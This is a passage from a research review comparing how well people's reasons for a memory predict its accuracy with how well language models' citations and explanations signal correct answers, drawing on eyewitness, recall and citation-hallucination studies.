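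The testing view treats a stated reason as a set of claims that might fail a check. Citing a 1997 history of the Boardwalk, for example, implies that the book exists and has a particular author, publisher and contents. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model that cites a work should also hold information about its authors and content. It proposes asking for such details repeatedly in separate sessions, as detectives do when they interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. Witnesses should give similar descriptions of what a suspect was holding if they saw it, but probably won't if they are guessing.

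In this view, Shaier and colleagues ask only that a citation corroborate the answer so that people can verify it, not that it be faithful. They also expect that many readers will never check, and that just seeing a citation will make those readers more trusting.

A calculation shows what checking could add. Suppose a model attaches a citation to every answer, and the cited work exists for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The presence of a citation then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and says nothing about accuracy. Looking up whether the work exists gives a ratio of 0.90 / 0.30 = 3. A reader who cannot look it up might instead ask for the authors in two separate conversations. Suppose the replies match for 80% of real works and 10% of invented ones, whether or not the answer is right:

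- Among right answers, the replies match for 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 73%.
- Among wrong answers, they match for 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 31%.

Matching replies are eight times as common for real works as for invented ones, but only about 2.4 times as common for right answers as for wrong ones. They are much weaker evidence about the answer because some wrong answers cite real works and some right answers cite invented ones.

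The testing view thus depends a good deal on the shared-memory view. If the cited works existed equally often for right and wrong answers, both ratios would fall to 1. A reader can avoid this dependence by opening the work and finding the claim there, but is then relying on the work rather than the model.

Repeating a question can also miss false answers that a model gives consistently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves the word "confabulation" for false outputs that persist whatever the prompt, random seed or sampling temperature. A model may support such an answer consistently too. Agrawal and colleagues separate groundedness, meaning that a statement has a basis in the training data, from correctness. For example, the belief that people use only 10% of their brains is well grounded but false. Common misconceptions are also a problem for the shared-memory view, because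 a false claim that many documents repeat can have plenty of real detail around it.

### How far the human comparison goes

Source monitoring in people is a useful comparison for part of this. The woman who attributed the news about the bridge to a newspaper inferred its source from a rule of thumb. If Niimi is right about publication years, GPT-4.1 does something similar when it dates a paper by the period when its topic was popular. Both methods give plausible and sometimes correct answers without a record of the particular event.

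People and models may also judge certainty in similar ways. Steyvers and Peters compare two ideas that arose separately. One is to estimate a model's confidence from how consistently it answers a repeated question. The other is a psychological theory that people feel certain when the candidate answers they generate internally agree. The similarity supports the testing view's use of repetition, but it concerns confidence in the answer, not where the answer came from.

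The comparison doesn't extend to memories of learning a fact. A person who read about the Boardwalk in a magazine may recall the cover, the train journey or the friend who lent it. Training adjusts a model's weights but leaves it with no memory of reading. A text-only model also lacks the remembered sights and sounds that people use in reality monitoring. The model learned phrases such as "I distinctly recall this" from people who had such memories.

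Training can nevertheless leave traces of how a model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts in sequence, replacing the names of famous people with random aliases so that earlier knowledge could not help. A probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, could distinguish aliases in the first set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, including aliases it had not been trained on. After some extra training, the model could report the stage at which an alias had appeared, with about 80% accuracy. Differences in the model's confidence did not seem to explain the result. The study shows that weights can hold information about learning that a confidence score might miss, though this information is closer to a record of how recently something was learned than to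 a memory of a document.

Models can also learn which sources to rely on. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) used one random tag for statements that agreed with the rest of the training data and another for statements that contradicted it. When the model later trained on new statements, it learned more from those with the reliable tag. The effect was small, and it concerned what the model learned rather than what it could report about its sources.

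A narrower source judgment is whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's weights. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, gave models of 7 to 8 billion parameters some questions they could answer only from the prompt and others they could answer only from memory. Probes of the models' activations identified the origin with an F1 score (a standard measure of classification accuracy) of up to 0.96, while classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.66. Activations can therefore contain good information about an answer's origin, although Abbas and colleagues found that the written citations of other small models hardly reflect it. Knowing the origin did not guarantee that the answer was right.

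Models do much worse when they have to state such judgments. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, had six open models produce some words and copy others from the user. When tested immediately, the models always recognised their own words. When tested after a whole block of words and without feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. The average, 57%, is not far above chance, so much of the gap reflects a tendency to attribute words to the user. People make the same kind of error when they mistake imagined words for ones they saw. Chauvet (2024), in *Memory Traces*, gave another small model word lists and concluded that its memory preserves little about where information came from, although the experiment tested only memory for the words, not their source. Both experiments used words from the current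 conversation, so they provide only indirect evidence about facts learned in training.

### What each view predicts

| | Shared memory | Composition | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human precedent | Strong memories bring true detail in people and in models | People also invent reasons, and models lack the episodes that make some human reasons informative | Reasons help more when someone asks for specifics |
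| Citations | Real works go with true answers | False answers attract sources just as easily | The presence of a citation says little; surviving a check says more |
| Fuller explanations | More specific detail goes with accuracy | Detail reflects fluency and style | More detail helps only by giving more to check |
| Value beyond confidence | Some, if confidence measures memory strength poorly | None | Some, from checks that the confidence score did not include |
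| Effect of training | Models can learn to report links they already hold | Models need source information during training | Rewards help if they depend on passing checks |

Evidence from people is a weak test by itself. If people's reasons predict accuracy, a supporter of the composition view can answer that they do so because people remember the episodes in which they learned the facts. Memory for general knowledge would be a closer parallel, since people have also often forgotten when and where they learned such facts.

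Citations and explanations can distinguish the views only among equally famous subjects. Even under the composition view, real sources could accompany true answers more often, because a model can more easily produce both for famous subjects. The shared-memory view predicts that some of this link will remain when fame is held constant, since a model can store one fact about a band well and another badly. It also predicts that the added details in an explanation will be true more often when the answer is right. The composition view predicts no such difference when the answers are equally difficult.

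Whether a stated reason helps predict accuracy beyond the model's verbal confidence depends largely on how well that confidence measures the strength of the memory. If the measure is good, the shared-memory and composition views both imply that a reason adds nothing. Otherwise, a reason could add something merely as a second noisy measurement. The testing view implies a larger gain, but a fair comparison would have to base the confidence score on the same number of repeated questions.

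An experiment can test these views more cleanly by controlling what a model learns about sources during training. *DebugLM* (2026) describes models that learned from tags on their training data to report the origin of their behaviour, and source-aware training applies a similar idea to individual documents. Success with these methods is compatible with all three views, because the composition view concerns models trained without such labels. A sharper experiment would teach an ordinary model to report sources for some facts, then test it on others whose sources it had never seen labelled. The shared-memory view predicts that the skill will carry over, even among equally famous facts, while the composition view predicts that the model will learn only to name more plausible sources.

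## Whether people's reasons for a memory predict its accuracy

Psychologists have tested whether the reasons people give for a memory predict its accuracy. In the usual experiment, people take a memory test and explain each answer in their own words. The researchers know which answers are right, so they can train a program, called a classifier, to tell explanations of right answers from explanations of wrong ones. The simplest kind, a "bag of words" classifier, counts the words in each explanation and ignores their order. It learns which words appear more often with right answers and uses them to score new explanations. Researchers can then compare the AUROC of those scores with that of people's own confidence ratings.

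### Reasons for recognising a word

Selmeczy and Dobbins (2014), in *Relating the content and confidence of recognition judgments*, asked people to write a justification each time they judged an item "old" or "new", and to rate their confidence as high, medium or low. They told participants nothing about the difference between remembering and knowing, so participants came up with any such language themselves. The phrase "I remember" strongly indicated high confidence, especially alongside words such as "when", "saw" or "distinctly". Some people were also sure that a distinctive item was new because they "would have remembered" it.

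This experiment linked wording to confidence, which may have little to do with accuracy. In *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition* (2026), confidence averaged 63 when people had the experience of remembering and 28 when they did not. Confidence differed much less by accuracy, averaging 50 for correct decisions and 41 for incorrect ones. The experience of remembering accounted for about 33% of the variation in confidence, and being correct accounted for about 2%.

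Dobbins and Kantner (2019), in *The language of accurate recognition memory*, trained a classifier that could distinguish people's reasons for correctly calling an item old from their reasons for wrongly calling it old. The classifier predicted accuracy considerably better than decision speed did. It also worked on justifications from two other experiments with different procedures, so it had not just learned the habits of one group of participants.

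The same approach failed for "new" decisions, probably because someone who calls a word new has no memory to describe. They may write "I don't recall seeing this" whether the word is new or they have forgotten it. Even a stronger-sounding reason, such as "I would have remembered it," could be given just as sincerely by someone who had forgotten a distinctive word.

*The Language of Recollection in Support of Recognition Memory Decisions*, a review of this work, adds that the classifier's scores track differences in accuracy between people. This helps in deciding whom to believe, but it also means that an AUROC calculated over everyone's pooled answers may partly measure who has a good memory, much as fame can inflate the apparent value of a model's sources.

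### Reasons for recalling a word

Gamoran, Raz Groman and colleagues (2025), in *Memory justifications provide valid indicators of retrieval accuracy across time*, studied recall, in which people produce the words themselves. In their online experiment, 421 people studied two lists of 16 words. They recalled one list after 90 seconds of arithmetic and the other after a day. They then saw each word they had typed, explained why they believed it had been on the list, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Two raters marked whether each explanation gave a specific reason. Having made up a story about a pearl necklace counted as a specific reason for recalling "pearls", but "I just remembered it" did not.

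Words recalled with a reason were right 94% of the time, compared with 82% for words recalled without one. These percentages come from a statistical model that accounts for the delay and for differences between people, and they correspond to 3.8 times the odds of being right. People gave a reason for about 71% of their correct recalls. Together, these figures imply that they gave one for roughly 39% of their incorrect recalls, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 and an AUROC of about 0.66.

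Some of the gap in accuracy may reflect confidence. After a day, people gave an average confidence rating of 4.9 to the words they could justify and 3.7 to the others. The gap therefore does not show that having a reason helps predict accuracy once the confidence rating is known.

A bag-of-words classifier using the wording of people's reasons predicted accuracy with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for their confidence ratings. This suggests that the wording carries some information the ratings don't, since otherwise it could outperform them only by chance. People gave their ratings after writing their reasons, so they could have taken the reasons into account.

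The gain is still hard to interpret. A six-point scale is coarse, and equally confident people may choose different ratings, so the wording may partly compensate for a crude measure of confidence. The two AUROCs also pool both delays. Recall was much less accurate after a day, so any predictor that picked up signs of the longer delay would appear to be good at judging individual memories. The study gives no figure for wording and confidence combined, which would directly measure how much wording adds to confidence.

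People in the study also used fewer tentative words, such as "if" and "something", when they were more confident (a correlation of −0.15), and more concrete words (0.14). Confidence had almost no relation to the use of words of certainty, such as "really" and "of course" (−0.03), or to the share of a reason that described details of the event (0.04).

As the researchers expected, reasons still predicted accuracy after a day, and they raised the odds of being right by about the same factor as after 90 seconds. But the accuracy of justified recalls fell from 99% to 82%. A listener therefore needs to know how hard the memory test was to judge how far to trust a justified answer.

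### What eyewitnesses say

In eyewitness studies, people usually watch a staged crime and then try to pick the culprit from a lineup, often of six faces. Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson (2022), in *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses*, trained a classifier on the words witnesses used to express their confidence after making an identification. These statements helped predict accuracy beyond what the witnesses' numeric confidence and response times could predict. They were more informative when the witness was good at recognising faces. Poor recognisers may have equally vague impressions whether they are right or wrong, so their statements would differ little between the two cases.

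These statements mixed expressions of certainty ("I'm positive") with reasons ("I remember his eyes"), so the result does not show which mattered. Gettleman (2026), in *A Machine Learning Investigation of Numeric and Verbal Metamemory Judgments*, separated them in three experiments. Verbal reports added information to numeric ratings in both word-learning and eyewitness tasks. When people predicted whether they would later recall something they were studying, most of the added information came from their reasons. In the eyewitness task, how informative a reason was depended on the certainty expressed with it.

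Greenspan, Lyman and Heaton (2024) found less added value when they used a language model. In *Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing*, they trained RoBERTa, a small model by current standards, to predict from a witness's statement whether the witness would put their confidence at 0–25%, 26–74% or 75–100%. On 4,541 statements from four datasets not used in training, it predicted the right band 71% of the time. No program could have scored 100%, because "pretty confident" can mean 80% to one witness and 60% to another.

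The witnesses' numeric confidence ratings still improved predictions of accuracy in the two larger datasets (1,678 and 2,499 statements). They made no detectable difference in the other two, but those had only 246 and 118 statements, so a real difference could easily have been missed. This doesn't contradict the finding that wording helps predict accuracy beyond numeric confidence. Seale-Carlisle and his co-authors trained their classifier to predict accuracy, whereas Greenspan and her co-authors trained theirs to predict confidence, so its training gave no weight to wording that was related to accuracy but not to confidence.

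Greenspan and colleagues also tested whether vagueness was informative. RoBERTa gives each statement a probability *p* of belonging to each of the three bands, from which they calculated

confidence entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The vagueness score is 0 if the model assigns all the probability to one band and 1.58 if it assigns equal probability to all three. "I'm 100% certain" scores close to 0. A statement from one witness who recognised nobody but thought the culprit might be there scored 1.52. Among highly confident witnesses, those who made vaguer statements were less accurate. After the researchers fully accounted for the numeric ratings, though, vagueness had a tiny effect in one of the two datasets they used for this test (p = 0.049) and no detectable effect in the other.

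Ayala, Smith and Wells (2025), in *Beyond the confidence-accuracy relation*, combined confidence, decision time and the wording of witnesses' justifications. Each independently predicted accuracy, and the three together predicted it best. Accurate witnesses tended to describe an absolute judgment, that a face matched their memory ("That's him"), while inaccurate witnesses tended to describe a relative one, that a face looked more like the culprit than the others did ("number four is the closest"). A witness who uses relative language may be choosing the best of several poor matches.

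The justifications also predicted whether witnesses were right to reject a whole lineup, whereas people's reasons for calling a word new did not predict whether they were right. This may be because a witness who rejects a lineup can compare several faces with a remembered one, and so has something to describe.

Response time seems to predict accuracy less well than confidence does. *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* reports that response time was a weaker guide for identifications and had no value for rejections, although fast, highly confident decisions were the most reliable. A person's voice may also help predict accuracy. In *The sound of accurate recognition memory decisions*, people answered with a brief, generic phrase, and they spoke faster, louder, at a higher pitch and after a shorter pause when they were right. Speech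 rate and pause length predicted accuracy beyond explicit confidence ratings. A spoken reason can therefore be informative partly because of how it is said, and a written reason lacks that information.

### Whether recollection explains the signal

Dobbins and his co-authors attribute the signal to recollection, arguing that people more often recover details of the original event when a memory is true and include those details in their reasons. Zhang and Dobbins (2024), in *Recollective Features in the Natural Language Used to Justify Memory Decisions*, tested this with BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor. A BERT classifier predicted recognition accuracy better than a bag-of-words classifier did, though the bag-of-words scores accounted for a sizeable part of the BERT scores. The BERT scores also predicted which words people would later recall, and the wording of the reasons predicted this better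 than numeric confidence did. Zhang and Dobbins take this as a sign that language is more sensitive to recollection than confidence ratings are.

Other evidence fits the recollection account less well. In the dissertation *Understanding Verbal Confidence Statements*, Grabman (2022) tested whether the information the classifiers use comes from recollection, and found results that are hard to reconcile with that idea. Grabman calls this conclusion preliminary because the analysis departed from the preregistered plan. In Gettleman's learning experiment, people gave their reasons while they were still studying the material, before they had anything to recollect from a test. Those reasons may have been informative because they described study methods, such as linking two words in a story. Recollection could still explain much of why reasons predict accuracy in recognition tests, but it is unlikely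 to be the only way a reason can predict accuracy.

### How feedback spoils the signal

A witness's wording can also reflect what other people have said. Suppose a police officer tells a witness, "Good, you picked the suspect." The remark gives the witness a new reason to feel sure without improving their memory.

Kenchel, Greenspan and colleagues (2021, *In your own words, how certain are you?*) showed 1,396 people a video of a mock crime across three studies and gave some of them confirming feedback about their lineup decisions. Feedback changed their confidence whether they reported it in words, in numbers or in both. It also changed how people described the experience of witnessing the crime, so it can alter what they base their reasons on as well as how certain they are.

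Grabman found that classifiers tend to overestimate the accuracy of witnesses who have received feedback. An invented example shows how this could happen. Out of 100 accurate and 100 inaccurate witnesses, suppose that 60 of the accurate ones and 20 of the inaccurate ones make firm statements. A classifier learns that 75% of firm statements are right. Feedback then raises the numbers to 75 and 45:

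| | Accurate witnesses who sound firm | Inaccurate witnesses who sound firm | Firm statements that are right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 75% | 3.0 |
| Confirming feedback | 75 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 62.5% | 1.7 |

The classifier would still give each firm statement a 75% chance of being right, which is now too high. By itself, this overestimate shows only that the classifier is miscalibrated. In this example, feedback also makes firm statements less diagnostic of accuracy, because more of the inaccurate witnesses had room to become firmer. Retraining the classifier on witnesses who had received feedback could correct its probabilities but could not restore the information that feedback removed.

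### How listeners judge a reason

People can notice useful cues in someone's reasons for a memory but use them poorly when judging whether the memory is accurate. In *Detecting recollection*, Gamoran, Lieberman and colleagues (2024) gave readers other people's reasons for saying they had seen an item before and asked whether each decision was right. The readers did better than chance and about as well as a classifier. They also rated how vivid, specific and confident each reason was, and these ratings contained more information about accuracy than either the readers' own verdicts or the classifier's.

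Listeners usually do worse with richer memories. Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, describe an earlier study in which people correctly judged 73% of true identifications but only 51% of false ones. Those yes-or-no judgments have an AUROC of 0.62. *Do False Memories Look Real?* describes a study in which observers watched videos of people recalling emotional events, some of which had never happened. The observers correctly identified 53% of the true memories and 60% of the false ones, for an AUROC of about 0.57.

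In their own experiment, Helm and Chen again found that people were too ready to believe identifications. Those who relied on what witnesses had said judged better than those who drew inferences from cues like the amount of detail. Ratings of specificity were useful in *Detecting recollection*, but they were ratings of short reasons for recognising one item, whereas an account of a crime can contain plenty of accurate detail about everything except the culprit's face.

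People can also distrust a witness for giving a specific reason. Dodson and Dobolyi (2017), in *Judging guilt and accuracy*, call this the featural justification effect. They showed people lineups of six similar faces with one marked as the witness's choice. Some people read only the witness's statement of confidence. Others also read a reason that either mentioned a visible feature ("I remember his nose") or could not be checked by looking at the faces ("I would never forget him"). The average ratings for highly confident witnesses were:

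| What people rated | No reason | Reason they could not check | Visible feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt, from 50% to 100% | 79 | 82 | 69 |
| Guilt, from 1 to 6, confidence in words | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Guilt, from 1 to 6, "100%" confidence | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Accuracy of the identification, from 0% to 100% | 87 | 86 | 64 |

The effect was just as large when the witness claimed to be 100% certain, so a misunderstanding of the witness's confidence does not explain it. Dodson and Dobolyi think that people look at the nose, see nothing unusual about it and conclude that the witness could hardly have recognized anyone by it. Their fourth experiment supports this, because the effect of mentioning a feature was largest when people could see the whole lineup, smaller when they saw one face, and very small when they saw no face. Yet being unable to check the witness's reason gave people no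 better grounds for believing it.

People trust a fully confident witness less when the witness cites a visible feature, and this discount probably makes their judgments worse. Dodson and Dobolyi cite earlier evidence that people recognise faces more accurately when they remember a specific feature than when a face merely seems familiar. People are also more confident when they remember a feature, so the feature may add little for a listener who already knows how confident the witness is, but it is no reason to lower the estimate. Helm and Chen cite averages from 15 studies in which witnesses who were 90–100% confident were right more than 95% of the time under good conditions. People in the featural experiments put the accuracy of fully confident witnesses at 87% when the witness gave no reason and 64% when the witness cited a visible feature. The comparison is rough because the researchers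 assigned those statements to faces at random, and none reflected a real identification.

### How much the human evidence supports

The evidence indicates that people's reasons for remembering an event carry some information about accuracy that a simple confidence rating misses. The clearest figures, 0.85 for wording and 0.80 for confidence, come from recall of word lists and include differences between people and between delays. Wording should add less where the confidence measure is better, and feedback can make even informative wording misleading.

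Nearly all of this research concerns events people witnessed or words they saw on a particular occasion, rather than facts about the world. Greene and Murphy (2020), in *Individual differences in susceptibility to false memories for COVID-19 fake news*, come closest to testing whether people can say where they learned such facts. They showed 3,746 readers of an Irish news site four true stories about the pandemic and two made-up ones. Participants said whether they remembered the events in each story and where they had come across it, choosing from a list that included television, newspapers and social media.

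About 23% of participants remembered at least one of the invented stories. Those who remembered both true and invented stories chose an average of 1.79 specific sources for the true ones and 1.15 for the invented ones, which had no genuine source. The number of sources therefore helped distinguish true stories from invented ones, but the difference may reflect how widely the media had covered each story, since participants could have come across the true ones in several places.

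## Whether invented sources and false claims go together

Researchers can often tell a model's invented references from its real ones without looking them up. It is much less clear whether an invented reference means the claim beside it is false, because most studies asked models for references without claims.

### Asking a model about its own references

In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues tested their interview method on six models, from GPT-4 down to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They drew 200 computer-science topics at random from a standard classification and had each model list five titles on each topic, or 1,000 titles per model. They searched the web for each exact title and counted it as invented if the search found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search at least 99% of the time. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its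 titles, and the other models invented between 59.6% and 76.7%.

The researchers then asked each model two kinds of question about the titles it had produced. Direct queries asked whether the work exists, in three wordings: a plain question, one that mentioned that a language model had produced the reference, and one that also listed other references for comparison. The researchers asked each question ten times and scored it by the share of "yes" answers. Indirect queries asked who wrote the work, three times in separate sessions. The same model then estimated how much each pair of author lists overlapped, and the researchers averaged the estimates. In their example, the model replies that a paper called "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists, but attributes it to Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and to Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

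For GPT-4, the best direct query separated real titles from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.887, and the indirect query scored 0.878. The indirect query beat every direct one for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Averaging the two kinds of query gave the best result for every model, though no method worked well on the smaller Llama models. Direct queries tended to fail on invented titles that sounded plausible, such as the title of a nonexistent survey of a field.

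Models did much worse in a later test of direct questions. *GhostCite* had 13 models judge 100 references from published papers, half of them valid, with web search switched on. On average, the models recognised 30% of the valid references and 46% of the invalid ones. If every reply was a clear verdict, they called 54% of the invalid references valid, so a reference they called valid was more likely to be invalid. The invalid references were probably hard cases, since they had already got past authors and reviewers. The references also came from other people's papers, so the test gives little evidence about whether a model can recognise its own inventions.

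Newer models seem somewhat able to recognise a work that doesn't exist. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) used the same question templates to ask models about made-up artworks and papers and about real but obscure ones. The models declined to answer more often when the work was made up, and tended to guess when it was obscure, perhaps because they had seen just enough about it to attempt an answer.

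### Why invented details vary

A model picks its words by sampling from probabilities. If training has firmly linked a title to its authors, almost all of the probability falls on their names and they come up every time. An invented title has no such link, so the probability spreads over many researchers who work on the subject. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible author lists, the chance that two separate replies match is

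P(match) = Σ *p*ᵢ²

Two independent replies match at least 81% of the time when the model puts 90% of the probability on one list, but 10% of the time when ten lists are equally likely.

This formula does not depend on whether the favoured list is correct. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three replies attributed it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. For an invented title on exploratory data analysis, two of the three replies named John Tukey, who wrote the classic book on the subject. Both invented titles were close enough to famous ones that the model had an obvious guess.

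The method partly measures how well known a work is, because it can also reject real works whose authors the model never learned well. In Niimi's sample, GPT-4.1 rarely got co-authors right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, so a real paper with 200 citations could easily fail a comparison of full author lists. The midpoint between guesswork and recall on Niimi's fitted curve is around 90 citations. Recall also varied about three times as much around the trend in the least-cited third of papers as in the most-cited third.

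Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding questions about the year or the venue. The year looks like a poor choice, because GPT-4.1 could give an invented paper the same plausible year every time if, as Niimi suspects, it dates papers by when their topic was popular.

Each repeat of a question also needs a separate conversation, because a model can copy its earlier replies. Fan and colleagues found that 3–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the same conversation.

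### Repetition and agreement across models

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested repetition on a much larger scale. Ten models produced 69,557 citations in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and Naser looked them up in three databases. The share with no good match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Each prompt was run three times. Citations that a model gave in only one run matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave in two or more. Agreement between models was just as informative. The match rate was 16.5% for titles that only one model gave, 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for titles from three or more.

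These figures may overstate how well repetition works for references from memory. Some of Naser's prompts supplied a list of candidate papers and asked the model to choose five. The overall share of citations with no match, 41.7%, seems to include responses to these prompts, because it is lower than the share when Naser asked for "seminal" papers (55.0%) or "recent" ones (74.1%). Papers from a supplied list are presumably real, and they would recur across runs and models because every model saw the same list. If the repetition figures also include them, part of the twentyfold difference comes from copying.

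*GhostCite* avoids this problem because its prompts asked for references without supplying candidates, and it found a difference in the same direction. It measured how consistently references recur across runs. Depending on the model, valid references averaged up to 0.58 on this measure, and invalid ones averaged no more than 0.23.

Repetition mostly picks out famous works. In Naser's data, the typical matched reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model, while a typical paper in those fields has 50 to 100. A citation that appears only once could be invented, or it could be a real paper the model barely remembers, and repetition doesn't help much to tell these apart.

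Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they learned the same false reference from the same documents. This seems rare so far. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models seldom reproduced parts of the fabricated references already circulating and usually made up different ones. It could become more common, because future models may train on papers that contain hallucinated citations. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 of them.

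### What the text of a citation gives away

Naser also trained a classifier to spot bad citations from their text alone, using 27 features such as title length, number of authors, year and whether there was a DOI (a permanent identifier for an online publication). It reached an AUROC of 0.876 on citations it had not trained on. When Naser trained it on citations from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth, the average AUROC was 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

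Citations with no match listed slightly fewer authors than matched ones (1.81 on average, against 2.07), used "et al." less often (5% against 22%), and tended to have later dates. No single feature scored above 0.619, so the classifier depended on combinations of features. *GhostCite* found a much stronger pattern in the dates, with 28% of references dated 2000 invalid, rising to 99% of those dated 2025. The models it tested came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so they can have seen few papers from 2025.

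Most of the citations that Naser's classifier learned to label as hallucinated were close to real ones. Of the citations without a good match, 58.3% fell just short of the threshold, 31% resembled a real title, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the citations just below the threshold, 71 turned out to be real. The classifier therefore learned mainly to separate accurate references from garbled ones. Counting the near matches as real would lower Claude Haiku 4.5's hallucination rate from 56.8% to 22.8%.

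The classifier's test may also have been easier than it seems, because different models and runs often cite the same popular papers. Many of the test citations could have had near-duplicates in the training data, even when they came from a new model. Naser left out reasoning models and the largest models, and the ten tested are small or old by current standards.

### Whether newer models still invent references

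Models do invent references, at least when they work from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* tested its models without web search and found fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated references and 31.8% were references with every checked detail right. These percentages are shares of all responses, including refusals, so the fabricated share of the references the models gave may be higher. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it declined about half of the requests. If its rate was the 10.2%, about a fifth of the references it gave were invented.

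A model's citations are more informative if it declines when it has nothing to cite. But only two of the 26 models declined a substantial share of requests, and they did so inconsistently.

Invention rates also depend on how the prompt asks for references. GPT-5 had an invalid rate of 51% in *GhostCite*, which required a fixed number of references. The smaller GPT-5-mini had a rate of only 11.4% in Naser's study, which told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, and it gave about half as many citations as most of the other models. A newer model isn't always better. Between generations, the rate for OpenAI's small model fell from 45.3% to 11.4%, while the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8% to 56.8%.

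*Citing Less Critically* (2026) gives a better estimate of how many unmatched references are invented. It had six models fill in the citations for 63,944 passages of scientific text, then audited 100 unmatched titles from each of two models. For GPT-5.1, 29.5% of citations had no match, but only 28% of the audited titles were fabricated. About half gave an inaccurate title for a real work, and the rest were correct references that the matching had missed. By that estimate, roughly 8% of GPT-5.1's citations were fabricated. The same calculation gives about 44% for the older Claude 3.5 Haiku.

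A Stanford study found that the newest models almost never cite works that don't exist, according to Губайловский's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Differences in subject, prompts and access to search could help explain why this result looks so much better than the biomedical one.

Access to search reduces the number of invented sources but doesn't eliminate them. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) checked 641 references from mid-2025 systems and found that 3% were fabricated and 64% had errors in their details. ChatGPT Deep Research, which searches extensively, fabricated none. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by search-equipped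 systems had probably never existed. Giving models a tool to test the addresses brought the share of dead links below 1%.

### Details that mislead

A detailed reference is not much more reliable than a vague one. Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 160 questions about farming and told it to provide references. Of the 450 references it gave, 385 did not exist. The invented references often included a leading journal in the field, with a real volume and issue that matched the year. The page numbers fell within that issue but often spanned parts of more than one article. Many of the listed authors were real researchers, although some were prominent in medicine and had nothing to do with agriculture.

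Someone who checked only the journal or the lead author would therefore have found nothing wrong. According to Naser, an early study by Walters and Wilder also found that fabricated references often combined real authors with made-up titles. In that study, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references outright and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Familiar names may even be a slight warning sign, since Yin found that hallucinated references in published papers disproportionately credit already prominent scholars.

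A model can also cite a real source by guessing its title. In Zuccon and colleagues' study, about 85% of the references that existed were Wikipedia pages, whose titles follow simple rules. A model asked how to control powdery mildew in mungbeans can cite Wikipedia's page on powdery mildew without having learned anything from it. A real source should be more informative when its title is hard to guess from the question.

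### Whether a real source makes the claim likelier to be true

The audits above checked references without checking any answers, so they cannot settle this. Zuccon and colleagues checked both. An agricultural scientist compared ChatGPT's answers with answers written by the people who had posed the questions. She judged 13.1% correct, 37.5% partly correct and 49.4% wrong. She also read 50 of the references that existed and judged whether each supported what ChatGPT had said about it. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

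| Support from the reference | References | Answer correct | Answer partly correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Partial | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| None | 39 | 7 | 18 | 14 |
| All | 50 | 9 | 22 | 19 |

Of the 50 references that existed, 31 (62%) accompanied an answer that was at least partly correct, compared with 50.6% of all answers. If ChatGPT gave as many references with right answers as with wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6. The true figure is probably lower, because in most of the 14 answers without references ChatGPT said it didn't know, and these count as wrong answers but add no references. With only 50 references, some perhaps from the same answer, the difference could easily be due to chance.

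References that supported ChatGPT's statements did not go with better answers either. Six of the 11 that gave full or partial support accompanied an answer that was at least partly correct, compared with 25 of the 39 that gave none. When asked how phosphorus affects soil carbon after farmers introduce a pasture, ChatGPT cited a fully supportive journal article with excellent evidence on that question, but its answer never dealt with phosphorus and was wrong. Even a model trained to cite its own training documents can give a correct citation with a wrong answer. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) found this in 6.2% of examples.

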